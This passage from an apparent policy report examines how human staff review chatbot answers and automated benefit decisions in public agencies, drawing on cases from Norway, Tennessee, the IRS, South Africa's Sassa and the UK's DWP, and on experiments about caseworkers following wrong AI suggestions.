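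A Singapore agency tried a similar division for ordinary enquiries. *Learnings from Implementing a Pilot Hybrid Question Answering System* (Lee, Venky and Eng Lieh, 2023) describes a pilot in which software found answers for customer service officers, who then dealt with the citizen. The researchers wanted an alternative to public chatbots, which had caused a backlash elsewhere when they gave inappropriate answers or none.

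### Agents who take over a conversation

Frida, a chatbot that the Norwegian Labour and Welfare Administration (NAV) launched in the summer of 2018, answers enquiries first. *Developing human/AI interactions for chat-based customer services* (Vassilakopoulou et al., 2022) reports that at peak times Frida handled as many enquiries as 220 service agents could. About one in five enquiries went on to a live chat with an agent.

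The agent who takes over from the chatbot, Frida, first sends a standard message asking for a minute to read the transcript. Then she looks for the misunderstanding that led to the transfer. Often Frida lacked a fact that it had not asked for. For example, the answer to a question about sickness benefits can depend on whether the user is an employee or an employer. The agent can ask the user which applies if Frida does not have this information.

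This is close to the best case for first-level review. The agent can read the exact words of the automated answer, and the person who received it is still there to hear a correction. But agents may have three chats open at once, which leaves less time to check each answer. One agent told the researchers that a summary from Frida would be better than reading the whole log. A summary would be quicker to read, but it would also be an automated output, and an agent who relied on it would not see a wrong sentence in the log that the summary left out.

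Some agents also consult Frida while they chat with a citizen, to look up a rule or confirm that it has not changed. This makes sense when the agent's memory is more likely to be wrong than Frida, but it is a weak check on the chatbot, which will repeat a wrong answer if its knowledge base is out of date. Istat's operators have the same problem because they work from the same articles as the software. They can notice that an answer departs from the article, but to notice that the article is wrong they would need another source, such as the regulation or a colleague who knows it.

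Two of the study's four authors work for NAV, which commissioned and partly funded the project. The project aimed to find new uses for the chatbot, so the study has no figures on how many wrong answers agents caught or missed. *AI/Human Augmentation* (2022), a separate study of handovers, notes that researchers had paid little attention to how chatbots and human agents work together.

The share of enquiries that reaches staff can change sharply with the channel. Tennessee's Department of Safety and Homeland Security, which issues driving licences, receives 3,000 to 5,000 calls a day and can answer about 1,000. It introduced a chatbot in December 2025 and began using the same underlying system for email in February 2026. According to a case study on Apolitical, a network for public servants, the chatbot answers about 70 per cent of the roughly 1,000 messages it receives each day. It passes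 20 per cent to staff, and the remaining 10 per cent contain no real question. The system answers only about 30 per cent of emails.

The explanation offered is that people in a chat type one direct question, whereas people who write emails describe their situation first. These longer messages are harder for the software to handle but more likely to contain the fact that makes a case unusual. Istat's requests in 2023 all came by phone or email, so its 40 per cent assumption looks optimistic unless many respondents move to the web chat. The Tennessee account is not an independent evaluation either, and it doesn't report how many of the answers were correct.

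### Choosing which cases a person sees

Agencies use three main signals to decide which outputs go to a person: the topic, the model's confidence, and a complaint from the user.

Dividing the work by topic is the easiest approach to plan. Istat could decide before launch that every question about fines goes to an operator, and later check that this happened. This works when the topic is a good guide to how much harm a mistake would do. It works less well for an unusual case within a routine topic, and it depends on the software classifying the enquiry correctly.

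Some enquiries have no single correct category. *Beyond accuracy* (Yorke, 2026) cites a British MP who asked the prime minister in 2006 to support women facing violence from their partners, and described a refuge that was running out of money. Human coders had filed the question under law and crime. Five versions of an automated classifier agreed, and three chose social welfare. If a council used such a classifier to route its letters, a technical setting could decide which department received a request for help from the refuge.

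With confidence routing, an agency can have a person check every output whose confidence score falls below a threshold. The score comes from the probabilities a language model assigns to the possible next pieces of its text. British government guidance describes sending uncertain outputs to trained reviewers. However, the score depends on how the agency has set up the model and where in the output it measures confidence.

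Yorke tested this by having GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, sort 1,200 questions to the prime minister into 21 topics. The experiment compared eight versions of the task, which differed, for example, in whether they included worked examples or asked the model to reason before answering. All eight were about equally accurate, matching the human coders' labels 68.2 to 70.3 per cent of the time. Yorke then applied the same hypothetical rule to each version, flagging for human review any output that scored below 0.99. The share flagged ranged from 0.9 to 41.0 per cent.

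In the default version, the rule flagged 36.0 per cent of outputs, and accuracy among the rest was 83.6 per cent, compared with 69.6 per cent overall. By these percentages, reviewers would have received about 430 outputs, including roughly 240 of the 365 that differed from the human coding. In the version that used step-by-step reasoning, reviewers would have received about 11 outputs, and around 370 that differed from the human coding would have gone through unflagged.

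The second result may have a technical cause. When the model reasons before it answers, the procedure may read the score before the model reaches its final label, so the score may not measure the model's confidence in that label at all. An agency that made this error would still have a nearly empty review queue, which its managers could easily mistake for a sign that the system was working well.

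The experiment covers one model and one task, and the human labels are judgements that may be wrong. No reviewers took part, so it cannot show how many of the flagged errors people would have corrected. It does show that "a human checks uncertain answers" can describe very different arrangements unless the agency states how many answers people check and how many errors remain in the unchecked ones.

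An agency might instead run several versions and send a person the cases on which they disagree. In Yorke's data, a person would have received 291 of 1,199 questions. Another 191 would not have been sent, because all eight versions gave the same label, although the human coders had chosen a different one. The versions used the same model, so they could make the same mistakes.

Complaints give the agency information it lacks, because users know their own circumstances. For example, Istat tried a chatbot in its contact centre that offered users an article and, if they did not find it helpful, led them to open a request. But people seldom question an answer that suits them, so a queue built from complaints will contain few wrong answers that pleased the recipient. It will also contain many correct answers that were simply unwelcome.

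Topic, confidence scores and user objections each miss different errors, so it makes sense to combine them. An agency could send all questions on topics where mistakes could do serious harm to a person, use confidence scores to decide which other questions need review, and give users a visible way to reach an official. These checks would still miss a wrong answer on a routine topic if it had a high confidence score and the user was happy with it. The agency will find such errors only by sampling answers that nobody has questioned.

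### Returning the correction to the system

Maragno, Tangi and colleagues (2022), in *AI as an organizational agent to nurture*, studied chatbots at six public bodies across Europe through 24 interviews with 18 people. In each body they found a small "AI team" made up of the chatbot, one or more trainers and a manager. Trainers write and update the answers and look into questions that the chatbot could not handle. The trainers' knowledge of the service and its users mattered more than technical skill. The manager divides the work and judges how well the chatbot performs.

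These bodies gave very different amounts of time to the work. One had a single trainer who spent 10 per cent of her time on it, while another had four who each spent 80 per cent. A large local authority had two full-time trainers for a chatbot that received 15,000 questions a day, or 7,500 per trainer, which is too many to read. The project manager said the team looked at questions that had no answer yet, starting with the most frequent topics. This is a good way to find gaps, but it misses questions that the chatbot answered wrongly.

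A central agency that helped businesses with registration combined the two roles instead. Its trainers maintained the chatbot's source text and spent about a fifth of their time serving clients. They also reviewed the chatbot's conversations with users, and the agency periodically repeated an audit of the chatbot. A trainer who heard about a wrong answer from a client could correct the text herself, but trainers who reviewed the conversations were partly checking their own work.

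In a small municipality, only employees on the chatbot project could open or change the chatbot's knowledge base. Counter staff who spotted an error could presumably give the resident the right answer, but they could only report the fault in the knowledge base, not correct it.

The six bodies were the ones that agreed to take part, from 14 suitable projects, and three of the chatbots were still pilots. Maragno and colleagues interviewed the people who ran and trained the chatbots, so the study is better evidence of how these people organised the work than of whether the answers improved.

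At NAV, chatbot coaches maintain Frida's answers. A sudden rise in questions on one topic alerts them that a system has failed or something else has gone wrong. They then write new answers, tell the website's editors and arrange recorded messages for callers. Watching for these rises catches new problems within minutes, but it would miss a wrong answer that Frida has given at a steady rate since the launch, because the figures would show no sudden change.

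Tennessee corrects the public website, the only source its chatbot uses. Over about three intensive weeks, staff found wrong information, missing pages and common questions that the site did not address. These corrections helped people reading the website as well as those using the chatbot. The department reasons that if the AI gives a wrong answer, the website must be wrong. That is a useful starting assumption, but a language model can also misread a correct page or combine two pages that do not belong together. If an editor finds no mistake on the page and closes the report, the fault will remain. The reporting form needs a category for wrong answers based on correct sources, and someone must be able to pursue those reports with the supplier.

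When an ice storm closed offices in January 2026, the department's staff added instructions that let the chatbot tell people which counties had closed theirs, and the instructions were live within minutes. Istat's plan is slower because an expert writes an article and a supervisor approves it before the material is used to refine the model. Approval is worth some delay, because a mistake in an article can reach everyone who asks. But the software may keep giving the old answer in the meantime unless someone can withdraw it.

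Istat's procedure is designed for cases that no article covers. An article that is wrong needs a different process, because the software will match it to requests without flagging a problem, and an operator who trusts the article will repeat the error. The first person able to notice the error may be an expert who sees the article by chance while handling something else.

After any correction, staff should ask the system the original question more than once. Even with unchanged settings, 65 of Yorke's 1,200 questions received a different label at least once in five runs, so one good answer doesn't prove that the fault is fixed. Anyone investigating a complaint also needs the stored exchange, because retyping the question may produce an answer that the complainant never saw.

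Correcting the source also doesn't help people who have already acted on the old answer. Istat planned to keep the personal data that links a respondent's requests for 18 months after closing a case. That should be long enough to find other business owners who received the same answer as the baker and write to them before they are fined, but the plan doesn't include this step.

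## Why a reviewer may be unable to change an answer

A service agent may know that an answer is wrong but be unable to correct it, because the software doesn't let her edit it or the agency's rules don't allow her to depart from it. In other cases, she may lack the fact that would show the error, or see the answer only after it has taken effect. Even if she receives the case before the answer takes effect, an earlier automated step may already have decided what matters to the claimant.

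These causes can occur together, so removing one may still leave the reviewer unable to change an answer. Someone outside the agency can often tell which causes are present, because each leaves different evidence.

### No means of editing

Many government guidance tools answer a question by matching it to a previously approved text and displaying that text whole. A frontline official who looks at the exchange sees the same words as the citizen and has no field for editing them. The French officials who edit a draft before sending it have much more control over the answer.

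*Automated Agencies*, by Blank and Osofsky, describes how American federal agencies produce such texts. Their study for ACUS included ten interviews in autumn 2021 with officials responsible for tools at the immigration service, the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) and the student aid office, and with staff at an agency that helps others build such tools. The agencies often bought the basic platform from a vendor and added their own questions and answers. None let the software write its own replies to the public. The agencies vetted every answer internally, usually through their lawyers.

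In some agencies, a small team got the tool's text from a central office, which might also supply it to the website and the call centre. In others, a larger team wrote text only for the tool and sent each piece to lawyers for approval. Either way, a staff member who heard about a misleading answer had to go through several offices to reach the person who could rewrite it. The approval process seems to have been a bigger obstacle than the vendor.

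Blank and Osofsky could not always tell who was responsible for watching for changes in the law. Osofsky later said in UNC School of Law's *Automated Government Systems Help Millions Access Legal Guidance, but Accuracy Concerns Remain* (2025) that just two or three people typically build and maintain a tool that millions will consult, and that they do not always hear about legal changes.

Fixed text, such as the answers given by the immigration service's chatbot, Emma, can mislead a person with an unusual problem. Blank and Osofsky imagined a permanent resident who wants to spend eight months abroad caring for a sick relative, and asked Emma whether permanent residents could leave the country for that long. Emma correctly replied that travel of less than a year usually does not affect permanent resident status. But an absence of between six months and a year normally breaks the continuous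 residence that a person needs to become a citizen, unless she can prove otherwise. That warning was on a web page that the resident would have reached only by following a link about something else.

A lawyer would have asked whether the woman hoped to become a citizen. An immigration official who read the exchange could have thought to ask this too, but could not have added a sentence to Emma's reply.

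The officials in the study were very confident in their texts. One said that "none of the content itself could ever be inaccurate", because the agency never published anything it had not approved. If a user marked an answer as inaccurate, this official assumed that the tool had picked the wrong topic. The resident's case shows the weakness in that reasoning. Vetting checks whether a sentence agrees with the law, not whether it fits the reader's situation. The agency would therefore take a complaint like hers as a reason to improve its matching, when the text on travel needed another line.

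These interviews took place before language models spread through public services. A tool that writes a new answer each time has no approved sentence to correct, so staff have to change the web page or instructions it relies on, as Tennessee's licensing department does. A frontline agent without access to either is as unable to change the answer as one working with a locked field.

An outsider can test whether fixed text is the cause by asking the same question twice with one important fact changed. If the wording of both answers is identical, the text is probably fixed. An error that stays online after staff admit it is a stronger sign.

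### No authority to depart from the tool

An official who speaks directly to a citizen could easily give a different answer from the tool's, but sometimes the rules require her to use the tool's answer. The best-known possible example is at the IRS. In 2008 the agency created the Interactive Tax Law Assistant, an internal question-and-answer program for staff who deal with taxpayers. Two years later it put a public version, the Interactive Tax Assistant, on its website.

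The internal tool had a sensible purpose. Staff used to look up answers in printed publications, and taxpayers with the same question could get conflicting replies. Under the new system, as Blank and Osofsky describe it, a telephone agent puts the questions on the screen to the caller, enters the replies and reads out the answer that the tool produces. The IRS concluded that its staff became more accurate, more consistent and faster. Many of them agreed: in a survey by the Treasury's inspector general for tax, 81 per cent said that the tool helped them give accurate answers, according to TIGTA's *New Web-based Tool Gets Good Reviews From IRS Taxpayer Assistors* (2011). (That is a measure of staff opinion. It cannot show how often the answers were right.)

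Whether telephone staff *must* follow the tool is less clear than that description suggests. The clearest official rule is in the IRS's *IRM Procedural Update* (2015), an amendment to the agency's staff manual. It covers the walk-in centres where taxpayers see staff in person and does not mention the telephone service. Staff at those centres must use the tool whenever it covers the taxpayer's topic. An employee who is about to tell someone "that is not taxable" or "you are not eligible" has to open the relevant topic at once.

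A later privacy assessment, the IRS's *Interactive Tax Law Assistant Interactive Tax Assistant (ITLAITA)* (2024), confirms that toll-free telephone staff and walk-in staff both use the internal tool. It says they use the tool for research and reference, which sounds less like a command, and it does not require them to use it. The IRS similarly told the Taxpayer Advocate Service, the taxpayers' watchdog inside the agency, that assistors use the tool to answer tax law questions. A part of the IRS manual for staff who handle calls and claims names the manual itself as their primary source.

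IRS telephone staff use the tool, and walk-in staff had to use it in 2015. A similar requirement for telephone staff would fit the tool's purpose, since callers were the people getting inconsistent answers, but these official documents do not show that one exists. They therefore do not support citing the IRS as an agency whose telephone agents may not depart from the software.

Having to open a tool is also different from having to repeat its answer when it is wrong. Under the 2015 update, walk-in staff turn to the publications and use their own knowledge if the tool does not cover a topic or has not yet been updated for the tax year. The update has no step for an employee who believes the tool's current answer is mistaken. A confident employee might take that omission as permission to disagree, but a cautious one, whose calls a quality reviewer may check, probably would not.

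Blank and Osofsky found cases in which it would matter. In one hypothetical case, the parents of a competitive swimmer ask the public version whether her university scholarship is taxable. The tool asks how much of the scholarship is payment for services she must perform. The university expects her to swim in competitions and help with fundraising, so the parents enter "All", and the tool answers that the scholarship is taxable. The scholarship may well be tax-free, because under a 1977 IRS ruling an athletic scholarship is not taxed if the university does not cancel it when the student cannot take part, for example because of an injury.

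Suppose that the parents phone instead, and the agent uses a version of the tool with the same question. An agent who remembers the ruling would want to know what happens to the money if the daughter injures her shoulder. The agent can correct the tool's answer before anyone files a return if she is free to ask this and act on the reply, but not if she has to read out the tool's result.

The rule may also allow only someone else to change an answer. At the agencies in the study, lawyers cleared the text, and call-centre agents had no say in it. Unless a reviewer has a way to reach the person who can change an answer, she can only flag problems with it.

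Staff manuals are often public, so an outsider can check whether they require staff to use the tool and whether they give a procedure for disagreeing with it. If staff must use the tool and have no such procedure, they probably have no authority to override it. Callers can also ask the agent what she would do if she thought the answer was wrong. She is part of a working escalation route if she can name a colleague with the power to change the answer, but not if she only agrees that a fact the caller raised is important and then repeats the same answer.

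### No information beyond what the software used

South Africa's Social Relief of Distress grant began in May 2020 as emergency help during the pandemic. It now pays about eight million adults 370 rand a month. People apply online, and the South African Social Security Agency (Sassa) automatically checks them against government databases and their bank accounts, repeating the bank check every month.

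A bank statement shows that money arrived, but not what it was for. Daily Maverick's opinion article *Flawed Sassa grant algorithms deepen inequality and violate constitutional rights* (2026) gives the hypothetical example of a woman who collects relatives' contributions to her aunt's funeral in her own account and spends them on the burial. When she then applies for the grant, the software rejects her because her account has received funds, and nobody gives her a chance to explain. Similar deposits are common in South Africa, where people lend money within families, save in informal clubs and receive payments for neighbours without accounts.

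An appeal should give applicants a chance to explain, but *Institute for Economic Justice and Another v Minister of Social Development* (Twala, 2025), the High Court judgment on the grant, traces how the government removed that chance. Ministerial directives in August 2021 introduced an electronic appeal that barred new evidence. In April 2022, regulations moved the grant onto a new legal basis, allowed only online applications, and cut the monthly income limit from 595 to 350 rand. If the bank check and the database check disagreed, the bank check prevailed.

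The official who decides an appeal under these rules may have full power to reverse the refusal, and she may be careful and sympathetic. But she has only the application form and the bank result, and a deposit that was over the limit when the software checked it will still be over the limit when she reviews it. The rules bar the applicant from giving her the explanation that would change the outcome. Two organisations that challenged the scheme, the Institute for Economic Justice and #PayTheGrants, asked the court to correct the rule on appeals by deleting the "not" in "may not".

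At the hearing, the government conceded that the appeal allowed no evidence beyond the application form. Judge Twala concluded that the procedure was too narrow and that it needed to become a wider appeal that admits further evidence and decides the whole case afresh.

His account of the automated vetting includes undisputed figures showing that, after the April 2022 rules, applications fell from over 15.8 million to just over 8.1 million and approvals from 10.9 million to 5.6 million. These figures do not measure how many people the software wrongly refused. The income limit had fallen at the same time, and allAfrica's *20 Years of Sassa* notes that everyone had to apply again, so some people will have dropped out for reasons unrelated to the bank check.

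The government lost the case, and the court struck down the regulations authorising automated bank verification and database checks, the legal scholar Mark Gaffley reports in Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026). The judge also ruled that one-off payments and gifts should not count as income, according to GroundUp's *Judges grill Treasury on SRD grant*. The Institute for Economic Justice, which is not a neutral source, says it won on every major issue.

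The government appealed. The Supreme Court of Appeal heard the case on 25 August 2026, reserved judgment, and had not ruled by late November. allAfrica's *Decision On Basic Income Support Delayed Until Court Ruling On SRD Grant* reports that the social development department was holding back its plan for a permanent income grant until the court ruled.

Counsel for the department and Sassa said at that hearing that about 15 million people were on the system, and that replacing automation with human intervention would cause "administrative paralysis". He accepted that outdated databases could wrongly exclude people, but said they could appeal and have their information corrected.

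The second argument is hard to reconcile with the earlier concession, though perhaps each is true of different errors. If a database still lists someone in a job she left last year, an appeal that checks a corrected record could fix the error without any new evidence from her. In the case of the funeral money, the bank's record is accurate, but only the applicant can say what the deposit was.

The point about volume is more serious, since no agency could interview 15 million people a month. But if new evidence were allowed on appeal, officials would need to review only the cases of people who appeal, and perhaps only those who have something to add. That could still be a lot of work, though far less than replacing the automated process.

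The same weakness can exist where a caseworker handles every case. In *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance*, de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues (2026) studied a Dutch city that uses a program called Avola to help decide who is eligible for welfare benefits. Avola applies coded legal rules to data about the applicant. According to the city's public register of algorithms, it makes no decisions itself, and the caseworker has the final say.

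The researchers worked with eight people from the city administration, the municipal ombudsman's office and civil society groups. Six of them mapped who controls what around the program and where information flows. The researchers used these maps to work out how the arrangement could fail. In one hypothetical scenario, prompted by an ombudsman employee's concern about old records, the city's data on an applicant are out of date, so Avola applies the law correctly to the wrong facts. The caseworker accepts the recommendation, and the applicant loses a benefit she is entitled to. De Troya and colleagues found no real person to whom this had happened and no evidence that the program had violated anyone's fundamental rights.

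They explain the imagined failure largely by saying that the caseworker trusts too much in software that seems merely to carry out the law. But a sceptical caseworker could miss the error too. If her screen shows the same outdated record and she has no reason to ring the applicant, she will repeat the calculation and get the same result.

The researchers read the city's completed assessment of the program's effects on fundamental rights. According to the assessment, nobody tracked error metrics. When asked about errors, the city had answered that they happen but are "so marginal that no number can be attached" to them. Monitoring experts could not have tested that claim without the numbers. The assessment also mentioned "legal tests" without describing them, so the ombudsman could not have learned much from it about how the city tested its coded rules.

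An outsider can look for signs of this cause in the appeal form and the refusal letters. If the form has no space for an explanation and no way to attach a document, the reviewer probably has nothing new to consider. A second refusal that repeats the reason for the first, without responding to anything in the person's explanation, suggests that the reviewer either did not have the explanation or could not use it.

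### Review after the answer has taken effect

Sassa's first months with the grant show the harm a late review can do. By the end of May 2020, about two months into the country's lockdown, it had paid only 116,867 people. It rejected 3.3 million applications in that first period, 2.1 million of them because the applicant appeared in the unemployment insurance database. Sassa later said up to 85 per cent of those 2.1 million rejections may have been wrong, according to allAfrica's history of the grant.

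That is an upper limit of nearly 1.8 million people, and the true number may be much lower. Even a perfect review could not have undone all the harm. A reviewer who finds the mistake in August can restore the grant and perhaps pay arrears, but people will already have gone without the food they couldn't buy in June.

Wrong advice is harder to repair than a wrong benefit decision. An agency can reverse the decision and pay the money, but a person who follows advice has taken the action herself. Blank and Osofsky give the example of a car salesman who wants to take a business degree and asks the IRS's public tool whether he can deduct the fees. After a few yes-or-no questions, it tells him that he can. The law is unsettled, and the IRS has won some court challenges to such deductions and lost others. If the IRS audits him, it is not bound by the tool's answer. If it seeks a penalty for negligence,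 he may try to show that he had a reasonable basis for the deduction, but only authorities on a closed list count for this purpose, and the tool is not on it.

If an IRS expert later rewrites the answer to warn people that the law is unsettled, the IRS cannot notify the salesman because it does not know who he is. He did not have to give his name, and the tool deletes what a user has entered as soon as he leaves the page or after 15 minutes without activity. Deleting the data protects his privacy, but it also prevents second-level reviewers from alerting people who have already received the wrong answer.

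An agency could ease this without collecting any names. Blank and Osofsky recommended that agencies publish an archive of each tool's past answers, explain what changed, and let users download their own exchanges. The salesman could then at least prove what the tool had told him. None of the agencies they interviewed had a public archive or seemed to be planning one. Osofsky said in 2025 that some had since improved their record-keeping and their warnings about how far users can rely on the answers. She and Blank also recommended protecting people from penalties if they had reasonably relied on a tool, but ACUS did not adopt that recommendation.

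A review is late when someone able to change the output first sees it after it has begun to affect the person. Refusal letters, payment records and appeal decisions usually show when each happened. With advice, often no one able to change the answer ever sees it, so it is better to ask the agency whether it could find everyone who received a particular answer last month.

### Review after the step that settled the matter

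A reviewer who sees a case before any final decision, has all the facts and is free to decide either way can still have no influence over the part that affected the person most. This happens when software acts at a stage before the human review begins.

In November 2026 the UK's Department for Work and Pensions (DWP) confirmed that it was testing a machine-learning model to help select claims for Targeted Case Reviews. These reviews look for incorrect payments of Universal Credit, the main British benefit for people on low incomes. According to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*, the department said that a member of staff would always decide the selected cases, and that some of the model's criteria had to stay confidential to protect the benefit system.

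On payments, this is a real safeguard, because the model does not cut anyone's benefit and nothing in the department's account suggests that the official has to agree with it. But the promise covers only decisions on the selected claims, and the selection itself harms many claimants. They have to go through the review and may worry for weeks about losing the money they live on, which the official cannot undo even if she finds no error. The Administrative Fairness Lab, a research group critical of the scheme, calculates that only 21 per cent of reviews find a payment error.

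A reviewer also sees one file at a time, so she cannot tell whether the model selects cases unfairly. For example, a model might pick 1,000 people from one group of claimants and 500 from another, even though the groups are equal in size and their claims are equally accurate. If officials then decide all 1,500 cases correctly and find errors in 21 per cent of each group's cases, they will have reviewed 790 people with correct payments in the first group and 395 in the second. No official could have detected this disparity from a single file. According to the Lab, earlier DWP tools disproportionately flagged older people, disabled people and claimants from abroad.

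The department has a good argument for using a model, since it cannot review every claim and choosing claims more accurately would spare people unnecessary reviews. At a success rate of 21 per cent, officials must review 1,000 claims to find 210 errors, and the other 790 people go through a review that finds no error. If a model doubled the rate, officials would find the same 210 errors in 500 reviews, and 290 people would be reviewed unnecessarily. The department has said that it will consider alternatives if the model does not perform as expected. But a higher overall success rate would not show that the burden of reviews is shared fairly, and the official at the end of the process cannot change the success rate or how that burden is shared.

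Reuben Binns and Michael Veale analysed arrangements of this kind, which they call multi-stage profiling, in *Is That Your Final Decision?* (2021), an article on Article 22 of the GDPR. In multi-stage profiling, several steps, some automated and some manual, together determine what happens to a person. Binns and Veale argue that this process does not fit the way lawyers usually approach the issue, which is to picture one decision at one moment and ask whether a human took part in it.

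For example, a hardship fund might receive 1,000 applications. Software scores them all and refuses the 600 with the lowest scores. Officials read the other 400 with great care and pay half of them.

The fund's officials exercise real judgement for 400 people, but the other 600 get a purely automated refusal. Binns and Veale warn that human input that looks adequate overall can hide full automation for some of the people affected. It is also unclear whether the decision is the score, the cut-off or the official's signature at the end, and the answer determines whether a human was involved in it at all.

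If the legal test is what the scoring could do to any applicant, the scoring is significant for all 1,000. If the test is only what the scoring actually did, it is significant for the 600, and an applicant finds out whether she was protected only after the software has processed her application.

Binns and Veale also point out that an early automated step can rule out later outcomes even when a human takes the last step. The officials at the fund can pay anyone whose application reaches them, but they could not have paid the woman who came 601st from the bottom of the list if a stricter cut-off had removed her too. More officials or better training at the final stage would not have helped her. Binns and Veale add that close attention to the final step can distract courts and regulators from earlier ones, where a model that nobody examines may have made the more important choice. They doubt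 that courts could interpret the law in a way that is clear, fair and consistent across realistic cases.

Two years later, in the SCHUFA judgment, the court dealt with part of the problem by treating a score as the decision when the lender's answer nearly always followed from it. That helps the 600 people the fund turned away, whose refusals followed from the score every time. It helps a Universal Credit claimant less, since the official who reviews her claim may well disagree with the suspicion that prompted the review. Her lawyer would have to argue that selecting her for review was itself a decision with a significant effect, and a court might reasonably think that a review that leaves her payment unchanged is not serious enough.

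An outsider can find this cause by asking about the people the reviewer never sees. An agency that says "a human decides every case" should be able to say how many cases entered the process, how many reached a human, and what happened to the rest. If every case did reach a reviewer, the outsider can ask whether she can close a case immediately when she sees no reason for its selection, or must first take the claimant through the full review.

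## Whether reviewers notice wrong answers

A reviewer who has the time, the facts and the authority to change a wrong answer will still leave it unchanged if she thinks it is right. Researchers have studied whether benefits advisers, civil servants, bankers, recruiters and child-protection staff notice wrong answers, and their results seem to conflict. Some reviewers repeated errors they would have avoided on their own, while others made sound decisions despite a faulty score.

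### Good and bad suggestions about food benefits

Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs in social services*, ran the experiment whose setting is closest to a public enquiry service. Between May and July 2025 they recruited 125 caseworkers from nonprofit organisations in Los Angeles. The caseworkers help people apply for food benefits and many other programmes but do not decide who receives them, so the results apply only indirectly to officials who do.

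Each caseworker answered 45 multiple-choice questions about the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP), the American food-benefit scheme, under California's rules. One question asks whether a client can deduct the cost of travelling to a medical appointment, which depends on her age and whether she is disabled. The researchers built the questions around mistakes that agency staff had made in real cases, and two specialists in auditing SNAP cases confirmed each correct answer. (Another of the researchers' examples is close to the washing-machine case. A client receives a cash gift from a relative, but in California the correct answer is that it counts as income.)

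A randomly chosen control group of 31 caseworkers answered without help from a chatbot. The other 94 saw a chatbot's suggestion with each question. The researchers had collected these suggestions from language models beforehand, with a helpful correct one for every question and a plausible wrong one for 35 of the questions. They decided in advance which version each caseworker would see, so they could set the chatbot's accuracy for each person at one of ten levels, from 53 per cent (21 wrong suggestions) to 100 per cent.

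| Accuracy of the suggestions | Number of caseworkers | Caseworkers' own accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 31 | 49.0% |
| 53–73% | 26 | 57.1% |
| 80–93% | 17 | 73.2% |
| 96–100% | 51 | 76.3% |

Even the chatbots in the lowest band helped on average, but wrong suggestions made caseworkers less accurate. The researchers measured this on the 35 questions for which they had both a correct and a wrong suggestion. Caseworkers without suggestions got 38 per cent of these questions right. Correct suggestions raised this to 73 per cent, and wrong ones lowered it to roughly half the unaided rate.

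Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy most on easy questions, those that the control group mostly answered correctly. Caseworkers got about three in four of these right without a suggestion, but only roughly one in four with a wrong one, so they were abandoning knowledge they would otherwise have used. A service agent who would normally tell any caller that a one-off gift is exempt could make the same mistake after reading a wrong answer from the assistant. The size of this effect is uncertain because only four of the 35 questions were easy.

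The caseworkers also ignored many correct suggestions. On the 35 questions, they answered wrongly 27 per cent of the time when the suggestion was correct. With chatbots in the top band, the average caseworker got about 11 of the 45 questions wrong, although at most two of the suggestions she saw were wrong. On hard questions, a chatbot that was always right raised accuracy from 22 per cent to only 65 per cent, so caseworkers missed about a third of these questions despite seeing the correct answer.

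The caseworkers' accuracy rose with the chatbot's until the chatbot was right about 80 per cent of the time, and then began to lag behind it. Gosciak and colleagues call this the "AI underreliance plateau".

In this experiment, caseworkers showed both automation bias and underreliance because they could not tell good suggestions from bad ones. How accurate they thought the chatbot was had almost no correlation with how accurate it really was (0.04). They reported following about 70 per cent of its suggestions. How often they agreed did not change significantly with the chatbot's quality and depended more on each person's general readiness to agree.

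Suppose a chatbot gives 36 correct suggestions and 9 wrong ones, and a caseworker follows 70 per cent of each. She will accept about six wrong suggestions and reject about 11 correct ones. If her manager tells her to trust the chatbot more, she will reject fewer correct suggestions but accept more wrong ones. A warning about the chatbot's mistakes would have the opposite effect. Only a better way of telling correct suggestions from wrong ones would reduce both problems. The caseworkers in the experiment made fewer mistakes than in this example, so they probably could tell the difference to some extent, or followed more suggestions than they reported.

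Whether suggestions do more good than harm depends on how much staff already know. On the easy questions, a correct suggestion added about 10 percentage points and a wrong one removed about 50, so a chatbot would have to be right more than four times in five to help. On the hard questions, a correct suggestion added 45 points and a wrong one removed fewer than 10, so a chatbot would help even if it were right only one time in five. These thresholds are rough because there were so few easy questions, but they suggest that an agency could do harm by showing staff suggestions on matters they know well.

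The software company Nava has built a chatbot for caseworkers like these. When Gosciak and colleagues gave it the questions from the experiment, it answered 76 to 82 per cent correctly, depending on the set. That is close to the threshold for the easy questions, although a chatbot would probably score above its average on those.

The experiment was harder than ordinary work in some ways. The researchers asked caseworkers not to look anything up, and the caseworkers said that only about half of the questions resembled their daily work. Agency staff have more training in SNAP and deal with fewer programmes, so a wrong suggestion might mislead them less. The experiment was easier in other ways. Caseworkers did not have to decide what to ask, and experts had picked the most helpful correct suggestions. On a smaller set of questions, Nava's chatbot scored 85 per cent with multiple-choice options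 and 76 per cent without them.

Almost 37 per cent of participants failed an attention check. The researchers kept them in the main results, reasoning that real caseworkers are distracted too, and found a similar pattern without them. The median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without. The suggestions did not save time, and caseworkers do not seem to have spent extra time checking them.

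### Advice from software and advice from people

The Los Angeles experiment cannot show automation bias in the strict sense, because no group of caseworkers received the same wrong suggestions from a human expert. Caseworkers might have been misled just as badly by those.

*Human-AI Interactions in Public Sector Decision-Making* (Alon-Barkat and Busuioc, 2022) tested whether people defer more to an algorithm than to a human expert. In three survey experiments in the Netherlands, participants received a prediction from one or the other that other evidence contradicted. The first two experiments had 605 and 904 participants, all members of the public, and the third had 1,345 civil servants. None of the experiments produced evidence that people defer more to the algorithm.

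This does not contradict the American result, because the two studies measured different things. By the Dutch measure, a civil servant who accepts nine out of ten wrong predictions from software, and the same share from an expert, shows no automation bias, but she would still be a poor safeguard against errors from either. An agency that wants to know whether its staff will catch a chatbot's errors needs to know how many they miss, regardless of how they would treat a colleague's advice.

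The second Dutch experiment also tested for what Alon-Barkat and Busuioc call selective adherence, the tendency to follow advice more readily when it fits a stereotype about the person concerned. Participants showed this tendency to a similar extent whether the advice came from an algorithm or a human expert. A reviewer who has it is most likely to miss an error that fits a stereotype.

The civil servants in the third experiment did not show the pattern. They took part shortly after the Dutch childcare benefits scandal, in which the tax authorities relied on an algorithm that used nationality to assess risk. Alon-Barkat and Busuioc suggest that the scandal made officials more alert to discrimination. That is plausible, but the second experiment tested members of the public, so the difference could also come from the officials' training or work. If the scandal was the reason, the effect may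 fade as people forget it.

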